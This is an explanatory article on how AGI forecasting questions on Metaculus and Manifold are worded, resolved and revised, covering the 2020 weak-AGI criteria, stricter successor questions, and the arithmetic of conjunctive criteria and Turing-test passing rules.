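# How AGI forecasting questions were redesigned after AI systems neared their first criteria

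## What an AGI forecasting question consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose intellectual abilities are about as broad as a person's, but there is no universally accepted definition. Forecasting platforms still ask when AGI will arrive. A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for how and when it will be settled. The conditions that decide the answer are called resolution criteria. Forecasters do well by predicting whether and when those conditions will be met, even if they define AGI differently themselves.

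The best-known criteria for AGI were posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2020. AI systems have since met most of them, but few people call those systems AGI. Question writers have responded with new designs, and forecasters have also turned to harder questions that already existed. Judging these designs requires some knowledge of the parts of a forecasting question and where it tends to fail.

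### Who asks, and how many forecasts become one

Metaculus began with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and put a probability on a future event. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, users compete for accuracy scores, medals and some cash prizes, without buying shares or staking money. The same essay lists the AGI question among the site's most cited. The combined forecast is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, according to the Metaculus FAQ.

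When the question is about a date, each user spreads probability across possible dates, and the platform combines these forecasts into one. In September 2025, the combined forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a quarter of its probability before 12 December 2025, half before 12 November 2027 and three quarters before 22 June 2032. It also had 1.8% after the start of 2200. The halfway date is the community median. It doesn't show the spread of the forecast, whose middle half covered six and a half years.

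Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. A share in "Yes" pays one mana if the answer turns out to be Yes, so traders can read its price as a probability. If a market stands at 29%, a trader who thinks the true chance is 40% buys, because she pays 0.29 mana for a share she expects to be worth 0.40 on average. Her purchase pushes the price up. Manifold's cofounders, James, Stephen and Austin, set it apart from older markets by letting anyone create a market and letting its creator decide how it resolves.

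The Forecasting Research Institute selects its forecasters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part over four months. Superforecasters are people with a strong record on earlier, shorter-run questions. Since June 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it presented in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the institute mostly reports each group's median answer.

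Even a carefully collected forecast can be reported as the answer to a different question. The institute asked that panel what share of its members would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario, and the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Readers objected that a vote share is not a probability, because someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025.

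### The parts of one question

The Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has all of these parts. The user Anthony (2020) opened it on 18 January 2020, and it can stay open until 1 January 2200. By late October 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast on it.

The target of an AGI forecasting question is what its author wants to ask about. In one such question, the target is an early, limited form of general intelligence. The criteria are a short list of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The joining rule requires one unified software system to pass every test, which makes this a conjunctive question. The answer can be no earlier than the date when the last of the tests is first passed, and it is often later, because separate systems may pass the separate tests years before one system passes them all. If passing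 any single test were enough, the answer would be the date when the first test was passed.

The joining rule affects what people forecast. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which used the Metaculus question as its reference point, one trader bet 500 mana on No, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. The bet may well have been sensible, but it was about a video game and a clause in the question, so it provides little information about general intelligence.

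The question also sets rules on evidence. In the copy of the text that Our World in Data (2023) published, the evidence can be either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can do what the criteria require. So nobody outside the company has to run the tests. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Only Metaculus administrators can enter a resolution, so presumably such a vote would guide them.

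The recorded date is the first day a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities. So if the panel decided in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 had qualified, the answer would be 2026. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put probability on past dates, and a few do. In the September 2025 forecast, 0.2% of the probability lay before 27 March 2020.

Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question's text once the question is open, because people have already forecast on the old wording. An author who later decides the criteria are too easy can therefore seldom change them. The usual solution is a successor question, a later question about the same target with different criteria.

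### When a question cannot be settled

Metaculus has two labels for questions it can't resolve, and forecasters receive no score under either. It labels a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. It did this for a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because some clearly had but nobody could establish how many. It labels a question "annulled" when the question itself is unclear even though the facts are known, as with one on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which researchers define in several ways.

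Metaculus has distinguished unclear facts from faulty wording only since April 2023. Before then, it resolved questions with either problem as Ambiguous. One example is *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), about a contest in which judges converse with programs. The question opened on 24 September 2021 and drew five forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it on 27 October. Readers cannot tell from the label which problem this question had. The case matters because the 2020 AGI criteria use the same prize to define their conversation test.

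Metaculus also requires that a yes-or-no question can in practice resolve either way. If only a Yes can be proven, experienced users notice that the question will either resolve Yes or not resolve at all, and they raise their forecasts. AGI questions are prone to this problem because no one can inspect every laboratory's unreleased models to confirm that none qualifies. Counting only publicly described systems mostly solves it.

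On Manifold, a market's creator may use personal judgment to resolve it, and may resolve it to a percentage. If the creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, Manifold's rules call for a unanimous decision by three moderators. If they don't all agree, they resolve the market "N/A", which cancels it and returns the traders' mana.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, compared with about 4% for questions their own AI system wrote. The comparison is weak because the 4% comes from three bad questions in a hand-checked sample of 100, with an uncertainty interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also ran for three months at most, while AGI questions run for decades, and questions are harder to specify the further away their resolution dates are.

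### Why AGI needs a stand-in, and how the two come apart

An AGI forecasting question needs to define AGI. If it only asked "When will AGI arrive?", forecasters would each use their own definition, and somebody would have to choose among them when the question was settled. The LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* (2022) describes how ambiguity leads traders to focus on the person who will settle the question rather than on the world. The price on a vague AGI market is then partly a forecast of that person's opinions.

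Exact criteria also have a drawback, because they can make a question resolve differently from what its headline suggests. A commenter on that post gave the example of a real-money market on whether the US government would forgive student loan debt. The rules defined forgiveness carefully but counted it only if it came through a law or an executive order. According to the commenter, the government then announced debt relief by another legal route, and traders who had been right about the event lost money. More detailed rules create more ways for the rules and the headline to differ. Writers of AGI questions must choose between exact and looser criteria every time, and the well-known questions mostly use exact ones.

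Write G for "a generally intelligent system exists by some date" and C for "the criteria are met by that date". A false positive is C without G: a system that lacks general intelligence meets the criteria. A false negative is G without C: a system has general intelligence and the criteria remain unmet. The forecast that a platform publishes is for C, and

P(C) = P(C given G) × P(G) + P(C given not G) × P(not G).

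Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI by the date is 20%, that a generally intelligent system would meet the criteria 90% of the time, and that without AGI a lesser system would still meet them 30% of the time. An honest forecaster would then answer 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42%. Reading that as the chance of AGI would overstate it by about a factor of two, and 24 of the 42 percentage points come from futures without AGI.

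Traders on Manifold can bet directly on whether this error, a false positive, will occur. The market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns the harder of Metaculus's two main AGI questions. Once that question resolves, the market's creator will judge whether the system that met its criteria deserves to be called AGI. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that it would not. The market is tiny and depends on one person's verdict, so this estimate deserves little weight.

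A criterion is saturated when current systems meet it or nearly meet it, so that it no longer distinguishes them from AGI. People who believe today's systems lack general intelligence can treat saturation as evidence that the criterion produces false positives, while people who think AGI is already here can conclude from the same results that the criterion worked.

### How technical questions miss their intent

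Some faults turn up again and again in technical forecasting questions, and most have nothing to do with AGI in particular.

The most obvious problem is *ambiguity*, where a term such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" means different things to different readers. Another is *underspecification*, where the criteria don't cover a possible outcome. For example, a question about whether speech recognition software will make fewer errors than people is underspecified if its criteria don't cover a journal article finding that the software does so only in business meetings.

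A *spurious resolution* occurs when an event meets a question's written criteria but is not the kind of event the question was meant to forecast. For example, a question about the nationalisation of an AI lab could resolve Yes if the US government nationalised General Motors to save the car industry and the company happened to have a self-driving research division.

A subtler problem is the *trivial pathway*, where a question seems to be about technical difficulty but something mundane decides the outcome. One example is the question of when an AI system will play *Angry Birds* better than any person. If hardly anyone enters the yearly competition, the answer depends on whether a capable team decides to try. *Montezuma's Revenge* may pose the same problem for the 2020 criteria, since a laboratory with a strong general model has no pressing reason to test it on an old game.

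*Failed parameter tuning* means a badly chosen number. "When could AI do 100% of jobs?" can have a very different answer from the same question at 99.999%, because a few odd occupations may resist automation for uninteresting reasons.

A question can also reward people for stating something other than what they believe, partly because of how it is scored. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule under which the score equals the probability assigned to the correct outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and reports 80% expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. No rule can help with a question on whether AI will kill everyone, since a forecaster who correctly predicts that it will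 would not be alive to be rewarded. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lists "Will all humans die by AI?" among markets that can never be resolved.

The last fault comes from selection. When many teams compete on one benchmark, the top score partly reflects how well a method happens to suit that benchmark's quirks, so the record overstates progress on the underlying skill. One attempted fix lets experts consider evidence beyond the benchmark. A question on whether a neural network would score 70% on a set of school mathematics problems by 2021 could also resolve Yes if a council of experts was 95% confident that a competent lab could build such a model, or that a result on another test was equally impressive. This helps when nobody runs the named test, but it does little about inflated scores and again makes the resolution depend on human judgment, which exact criteria had avoided.

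### Five tests for a design

Most of these faults bear on one or another of five things to ask about any proposed set of AGI criteria.

1. Can a system without general intelligence meet it? This is the false-positive test. Adding a requirement to a conjunctive question can lower this risk and never raises it.
2. Can a generally intelligent system fail it? Here an added requirement works the other way. A system that matches people at all intellectual work would still fail a criterion that demands skilled hands.
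3. Does it fire early or late? Criteria can be right about whether AGI arrives and wrong by years about when. A known delay is tolerable, because readers can subtract it. An unknown one makes the forecast date hard to use.
4. Can it be settled in practice? Somebody has to run the test or publish the data, possibly decades from now, and somebody has to be able to declare a No as well as a Yes.
5. Can it be gamed? Developers may train on the test's own items, or report the best of many attempts, and meet the criteria without the ability that the criteria were supposed to detect.

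## The 2020 criteria and how far AI systems have met them

Anthony's question about weakly general AI, number 3479 on Metaculus, has four criteria. In the wording that Our World in Data copied in March 2023, an AI system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
2. score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable set of questions where people also score above 90%;
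3. reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from visual input and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

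One "unified" system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while it plays the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of specialised programs under one name and, according to the text, is not really meant as an extra test of introspection.

By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought only the game criterion remained unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited three OpenAI language models with meeting the others: GPT-4.5 for the conversation test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. Even if he was right about each, he was combining results from different models, while the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria.

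### The Loebner Silver problem

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a regular contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, reconstructs the 2018 rules for the finals, in which four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, so each program faced 100 minutes of questioning in all. A program won silver if it fooled half the judges. Mitsuku, the chatbot that won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, fell far short of that.

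According to the post, even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If judges can't tell a program from a person, each has a 50% chance of picking wrongly, and the chance that at least two of the four do so is 11/16, or 69%. The program would therefore miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. The criterion requires a system to win "reliably", but nobody has said how many contests it would need to win.

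The best evidence that a system has met this criterion is a study from March 2025. According to a comment on the Manifold market *AGI When?*, participants picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. If Loebner judges did the same, independently of each other, the model would fool at least two of four in 94% of contests. But the study's conversations lasted only five minutes. A Loebner judge has 25 minutes and can keep pressing on any weakness that turns up, which is why the May 2023 post calls this the hardest of the four criteria. The study is therefore good evidence about short conversations with ordinary people, but much weaker evidence about longer ones with experts.

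People also disagree about what counts as passing the Turing test and what passing would mean. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) reports that some people think language models have passed and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they haven't passed.

A more capable model can even be worse at passing for a human. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, noted that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. A judge can also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for instructions for making a chemical weapon and recognising the moralising refusal. Developers could probably train both habits away, but they would have to want a product that impersonates people, so the criterion partly tests whether anyone has chosen to build one.

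The organisers also discontinued the Loebner Prize after the 2019 contest, which had a very different format and no judges. Metaculus opened its question about a Loebner silver medal two years after that contest and later resolved it as Ambiguous. For question 3479, somebody would have to recreate the old finals, or the people settling the question would have to accept a substitute. A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 60%. In December 2024 that question was closed and awaiting resolution.

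### The Winograd and SAT criteria

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "The bottle didn't fit in the bag because it was too small", "it" refers to the bag, but if "small" becomes "large", "it" refers to the bottle. WinoGrande is a much larger set of such items, built to be harder to solve through statistical shortcuts in the wording.

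Mollick's choice of GPT-3 looks generous, because the criterion asks for a robust version of the test and names WinoGrande, on which GPT-3 scored well below 90%. Later models have done far better, and the exact date hardly matters to the question now. When a trader on Manifold's weak AGI market wrote that AI had met every requirement except the Turing test and unification, the reply was an objection about *Montezuma's Revenge*, and nobody mentioned Winograd schemas.

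GPT-4 was the first system with a credible claim to meeting the SAT criterion, in 2023. OpenAI's technical documentation reported scores near or above the threshold, according to Blockchain.News, which also cautions that independent confirmation varies. AI systems' ability to do the mathematics is no longer in serious doubt. The ten-exam limit on training data is a bigger obstacle, because language models learn from huge collections of web text that are likely to include SAT exams from 2015 to 2020. One trader on Manifold guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that nobody would remove them from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders couldn't confirm that a model complied with the limit.

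If the limit applies, a model that is excellent at mathematics could still fail because of its training data, which would be a false negative. Without the limit, a high score might partly reflect memorization of the exam. Under the rule about page images, a score obtained from typed-out questions wouldn't count.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT exam* closed with a combined forecast of 70% from 394 people. At the end of December 2024, it too was awaiting resolution.

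### Twenty-four rooms in a hundred hours

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a series of rooms, some of them locked until the player finds a key. Points are rare, which makes the game hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a program that never scores gets no feedback on which actions helped. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) recounts that DQN, a program that had learned many other Atari games, scored nothing on this one in 2015.

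Go-Explore, a method from 2019, got much further. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, picks one, goes back to it and explores from there, so it doesn't lose track of promising places. It went on to surpass human performance on the game, but with far more practice than the question allows. Carlson's own tests of Go-Explore gave it 60 million frames of play. The question allows less than 100 hours. At 60 frames a second that comes to

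100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames,

while 60 million frames are about 278 hours, nearly three times the allowance. Go-Explore also had help that the criterion doesn't seem to permit. The program returned to earlier situations by restoring saved snapshots of the game, which a player with standard controls can't do, and it used knowledge specific to the game, such as which keys the player holds. And Go-Explore can't hold a conversation or sit an exam.

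Other recent research on learning from scratch is further from meeting the criterion. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that reward a program for finding new or surprising things score zero on the game. Its own method achieved "non-trivial performance" within 20 million steps, where an older method needed 50 million. If a step lasts four frames, as it does in Carlson's experiments, 20 million steps are about 370 hours, and non-trivial play falls far short of 24 rooms. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a language model with a learning program but tested it only in the first room, where the task was to fetch a key and open a door. The designers had also told the program which facts to track: four locations and whether it held the key.

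None of these attempts used a leading general-purpose model, which might do much better. In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through all of *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The run took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours, including thinking time, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. CozyBlaze warned against treating it as a benchmark. Whether a similar run on *Montezuma's Revenge* met the 2020 criterion would be open to dispute, because the criterion allows "just visual inputs" and counts real-time play. In the *Portal* run, the software paused the game while the model thought and supplied the player's position along with the screenshots.

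People would also argue about the word "learn", because the text doesn't rule out relevant earlier training. A language model has probably read guides to the game, so it may be applying what it read. A developer could also train a model on many similar games and then give it 99 hours on this one.

This matters because the game is the only one of the four criteria that requires a system to learn a skill within a fixed amount of experience. One forecaster argued that without it the question would be far from AGI. That seems only partly right to me if the test allows so much preparation. A strict version, with no guides or close relatives of the game in training, would measure this kind of learning, which the exam and the pronoun test leave out.

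### How the wording changed

An early copy of the question refers to the "first Artificial General Intelligence system" rather than weak AGI, but has the same four criteria. The name had changed by 19 April 2022, when the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quoted the writer Scott Alexander on Metaculus's forecast for "Weakly general AI".

Whoever renamed the question left much of the old text in place. The copy from Our World in Data has the new title, but its introduction still discusses when "general AI" may arrive and cites surveys about human-level machine intelligence. The edit lowered the stated target without changing the criteria. The question may have been renamed to distinguish it from a stricter AGI question that Metaculus opened later in 2020, but the exact date and reason are unclear.

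The ten-exam limit was removed separately. It is still in the March 2023 copy, under the new title, and people were still citing it in debates in 2024, but later copies omit it. The date and reason for this change are also unclear, though the difficulty of checking anyone's training data would be a sufficient reason. Removing the limit made the criteria easier to meet, so forecasts from before and after the edit are not strictly about the same event.

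### The arithmetic of four criteria and a wait

Let T₁ to T₄ be the dates when some system could first meet each criterion, and W the wait until somebody shows one system meeting them all. The answer is then usually no earlier than

max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄) + W.

Requiring all the criteria to be met together delays a forecast more than people tend to expect. Suppose each of the four criteria has an 80% chance of being within reach by some year. If they are independent, the chance that all four are within reach is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For an even chance of all four, each would need an 84% chance. In practice, the same advances help with several criteria at once, so the joint chance is between 41% and 80%.

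The wait can be long even when the capability is there. Suppose a capable system exists and qualifying tests happen at random, at a rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that nobody has run one after t years is e^(−0.5t), which falls to one half at

t = ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

The wait has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 2.8 years and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 4.6. If a perfect imitator also fails 31% of Loebner-style contests by chance, successful tests happen only 0.34 times a year and the median wait rises to 2.0 years. The rate of 0.5 tests a year is only an illustration, but a low rate is believable because no company needs to test its model on a defunct chatbot contest, an old exam and a 1980s video game.

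Two rules could shorten the wait. One accepts a developer's credible statement, and the other backdates the answer to the system's first public description. Backdating helps only if the people who eventually run the tests use an old model, and they would probably use the newest one.

### Why the forecast moved

The table gives the community median on various dates, and how far away it was at the time.

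| Date of reading | Community median | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | 10.6 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 | Anthony |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | Anthony |
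| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | about 2 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2026 (date uncertain) | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 | Metaculus |

News about AI capabilities probably caused much of the fall in 2022. After about a year in the 2040s, the median dropped to 2033 within a week in April. Alexander suggested that three announcements caused the drop: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which showed how to balance a model's size against its training data. The number of forecasters also rose by about a quarter in a month, and the newcomers may have held earlier dates. The change of name might have contributed too, if it happened that spring.

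Some forecasts already reflected doubt that anyone would demonstrate a qualifying system. One forecaster's main worry was that nobody would try to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. After DeepMind announced Gato in May 2022, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games, this forecaster moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026.

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported that by 24 March 2023 the median forecast was "a little over two years" away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 from around 750 forecasters, compared with 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had forecast.

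After that, the median date stopped getting closer. Between December 2024 and July 2026 it moved 20 months later, staying roughly two years away, even though AI systems improved a great deal. This would be expected if the forecast depended mainly on how long it takes for a demonstration to happen. If tests arrive at random at a steady rate, forecasters learn nothing from a year without one about when the next will come, so the median moves back by a year.

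Growing pessimism about AI in general probably doesn't explain the later date for weakly general AI. From October 2025 to spring 2026, the median for that question moved six months later, while the median for the stricter Metaculus question moved about ten months earlier, from June 2033 to August 2032. General pessimism should have pushed both dates back. The delay probably came from the easier question's own criteria, but the medians don't show whether forecasters were waiting for a demonstration or believed the game is hard for current systems.

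Traders' comments suggest that doubt about resolution was at least part of the reason. The creator of the weak AGI market on Manifold more or less expected weak AGI by the end of 2025 but bet on No because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it. Another trader asked what would happen if nobody ever ran the Loebner test.

In March 2026 Mollick, citing Stefan Schubert, said that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, 2026). Nine days after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the forecast was October 2027, so the difference was a matter of months. The later forecast is still odd, because AI systems had come close to meeting many of the criteria in between.

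The latest reading breaks the pattern, but one record dates it to July 2026 and another to October. Autumn is the better guess, because the weakly general AI question had 682 comments on Metaculus at the time of the reading, against 592 in the spring, and its median was nearly a year earlier than the other July figure. The stricter question's median had also moved earlier, to November 2030, which suggests that forecasters were responding to news about AI capability in general. The forecast gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving before 23 September 2026. If the autumn date is right, some forecasters thought a qualifying system had already been announced but not yet proven to meet the criteria.

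## Successor questions with harder tests

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has written several of Metaculus's AI questions, opened a stricter AGI question, number 5121, in August 2020, seven months after the first, number 3479. AI systems were still far from meeting the first question's criteria, so the new one wasn't a response to saturation. By early 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast on it.

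### Four harder criteria

Question 5121 asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". One unified system has to:

1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and try to unmask the computer;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read, once it has suitable robotic hardware;
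3. average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
4. solve at least 90.0% of the "interview-level" problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

The first three tests follow the text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* copied in February 2026. The APPS threshold comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that resolves by the same criteria as the Metaculus question. A single demonstration is enough for the conversation and car tests. The evidence rules are the same as in question 3479, so a credible statement by the developers would also be enough.

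According to the text, at least some humans can meet each criterion, but they needn't be the same humans. Very few people could average 90% across subjects from law to medicine to physics, and fewer still could also solve nine in ten programming problems on the first try. An AI system with exactly the abilities of an ordinary adult would therefore fail question 5121's criteria, a false negative for anyone who thinks ordinary adults are generally intelligent.

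Some of this wording must be newer than the question, because the paper that introduced MMLU appeared in September 2020 and the one that introduced APPS in May 2021. Barnett or Metaculus presumably revised the criteria after people had started forecasting.

A later edit made the question easier by removing a minimum score from the MMLU criterion. Manifold still has the older wording, which required at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 survey of AGI markets, quotes the same minimum from Metaculus. The February 2026 copy has only the average, and so does a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The edit therefore dates from 2025 or early 2026, but the reason for it is unclear.

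The minimum did real work. Without it, a system that scores 93% in 52 subjects and only 60% in the other five still averages

(52 × 93 + 5 × 60) / 57 = 90.1%

and meets the criterion. A system could even score zero in one subject, if it scored 92% in all the others. For a question about *general* intelligence, a floor under every subject seems closer to the target than an average. But a floor is also fragile. If the official answers are wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in one subject, a system that knows the right answer every time scores below 75% there and fails the whole question. An average over 57 subjects dilutes that kind of error.

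### Which criteria 2026 systems meet

Leading models almost certainly meet the MMLU criterion. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 88.7%, according to *Forecasting AGI*, and later models have improved greatly on much harder tests. But developers have little reason to keep reporting results on a test that no longer separates their models, so it is hard to date when the criterion was met. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in November 2025. The forecast at that time gave a 25% probability to dates before the end of 2024, so some forecasters evidently thought it had already happened. It also gave 6.3% to dates after 2039, which is hard to explain except as doubt about whether anyone would ever settle the question.

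The APPS criterion is less certain. It uses strict accuracy, so a program counts only if it passes every one of a problem's test cases. It also allows only one attempt per problem. A system that solves half the problems on one try would solve 97% of them with the best of five independent tries (1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97). GPT-4 scored 22%. Nobody had run most of the best models on APPS, so in 2025 the survey guessed that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%, based on its results on another coding test.

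A leading 2026 model very likely has the skill, but it could still miss a high threshold on an old dataset. If faulty test cases make 12% of the problems unsolvable, a perfect programmer scores 88%. Somebody also has to run the test and publish the score. Metaculus' 2022 question on APPS scores, which concerns an easier tier of the same dataset, closed in September 2025 and was still awaiting resolution in June 2026.

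The two remaining tests, the conversation test and the car-building test, are probably both unmet. No published experiment comes near the two hours of adversarial questioning that the conversation test requires. A company whose general-purpose system had built the car would have good reason to show it, and forecasters in March 2026 still expected the whole question to take years to resolve.

### What the model car measures

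To build the car, a system has to read long instructions, recognise many small parts, keep track of what it has done and notice when a piece doesn't fit. Multiple-choice questions barely test these intellectual abilities. The system also has to hold tiny screws without dropping them, which depends on motors, sensors and a type of practice that has little to do with reasoning. It could fail at this without lacking intelligence, just as a person who has lost the use of their hands could.

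*Forecasting AGI* considered robotics the likely limiting factor among the four criteria, and noted that an AI system might do every intellectual task before any system meets the robotics criterion. The survey also doubted that AI needs robotics to transform society. If AI can meet the other three criteria in 2028 but the car criterion only in 2032, the question's answer is 2032 or later, which is at least four years too late for a reader who cares only about intellectual work. Forecasters could correct for this with a separate forecast for the car. With only the joint forecast, they have to guess how much of the wait is due to robotics.

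The argument for the criterion is that people use intelligence in the physical world, and that a text-only system may have large, unnoticed gaps in its understanding of objects and space. That is a fair reason to test such abilities, but not a strong reason to test them through dexterity. A system that watched through a camera and talked an inexperienced person through the assembly would show most of the same understanding.

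The car test also does little to prevent false positives. One success is enough, and a laboratory could spend months training a robot on this kit or similar ones. The "unified" clause helps somewhat, because the same system must also be able to name parts and report its progress. Overall, the criterion probably delays the date more than it improves the measurement.

Question 5121 may be too weak in another way. The creator of the Manifold market on that point worried that a "rigid" model, one that can't develop really new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. His rough test is whether a fundamental limitation keeps the winning system from other work, such as running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it would only need more computing power and resources. If he is unsure, he may poll a few AI safety researchers and resolve the market to their average probability.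 Only seven people had traded on the market by April 2026.

The worry is reasonable, because none of the four criteria requires a system to pursue a goal for longer than it takes to build a model car. *Forecasting AGI* made a similar point in 2025, noting that systems that excelled at exams and coding were not yet independent enough to replace remote workers. The same question can therefore be too strict about manual dexterity and too lenient about sustained work, and making the existing criteria harder would fix neither fault.

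### One conversation test in place of four criteria

When another writer adopted Barnett's 2020 criteria as a definition of AGI, Barnett replied that they were "out of date" and pointed to a newer question of his that he thought clearer, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (question 11861). It opened on 19 July 2022 and drops the exam, the programming problems and the model-car assembly. Because it predates GPT-4, it too was an attempt at a better definition, not a reaction to models that had met the old one.

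The earlier question has an adversarial Turing test but doesn't say who the judges are or how many of them the AI must fool. Question 11861 supplies most of what was missing:

- *Long* means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- *Informed* means that all the judges, and all the human participants they compare it with, have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
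- *Adversarial* means that the judges do their best to find the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. Everyone except the AI wants the AI to lose.

The test can use any medium that permits natural language. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The question resolves on the date of the first credible report of a pass, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether the test was well designed and free of cheating.

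The definition of "long" still leaves a gap because it covers the AI's combined time with all the judges. Ten judges who each took a 12-minute turn would seem to satisfy it, though an administrator might well reject such a test as badly designed.

The passing rule is more lenient than it may look. Suppose there are five human participants. Twenty percent of five is one, so a judge counts in the AI's favour unless that judge ranks the AI below every human. If the AI is truly indistinguishable from the humans, it is equally likely to land in any of the six places, and a judge ranks it last with probability 1/6. With ten independent judges, it fails only if six or more rank it last:

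P(pass) = 1 − P(at least 6 of 10 rank it last) = 1 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.998.

So a perfect imitator almost never fails by bad luck, which is a clear improvement on the Loebner finals, where it would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. But much worse imitators also pass. The AI passes even if five of the ten judges rank it last, although the experts have picked it out three times as often as they would by guessing.

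Repeating the test makes this worse, because the question resolves the first time an AI passes and doesn't limit the number of attempts. The table shows what happens for AIs of different quality, with five human participants and ten independent judges.

| Chance that a judge ranks the AI last | Chance of passing one test | Chance of at least one pass in five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (indistinguishable) | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
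| 50% | 62% | 99% |
| 60% | 37% | 90% |
| 70% | 15% | 56% |
| 80% | 3% | 15% |

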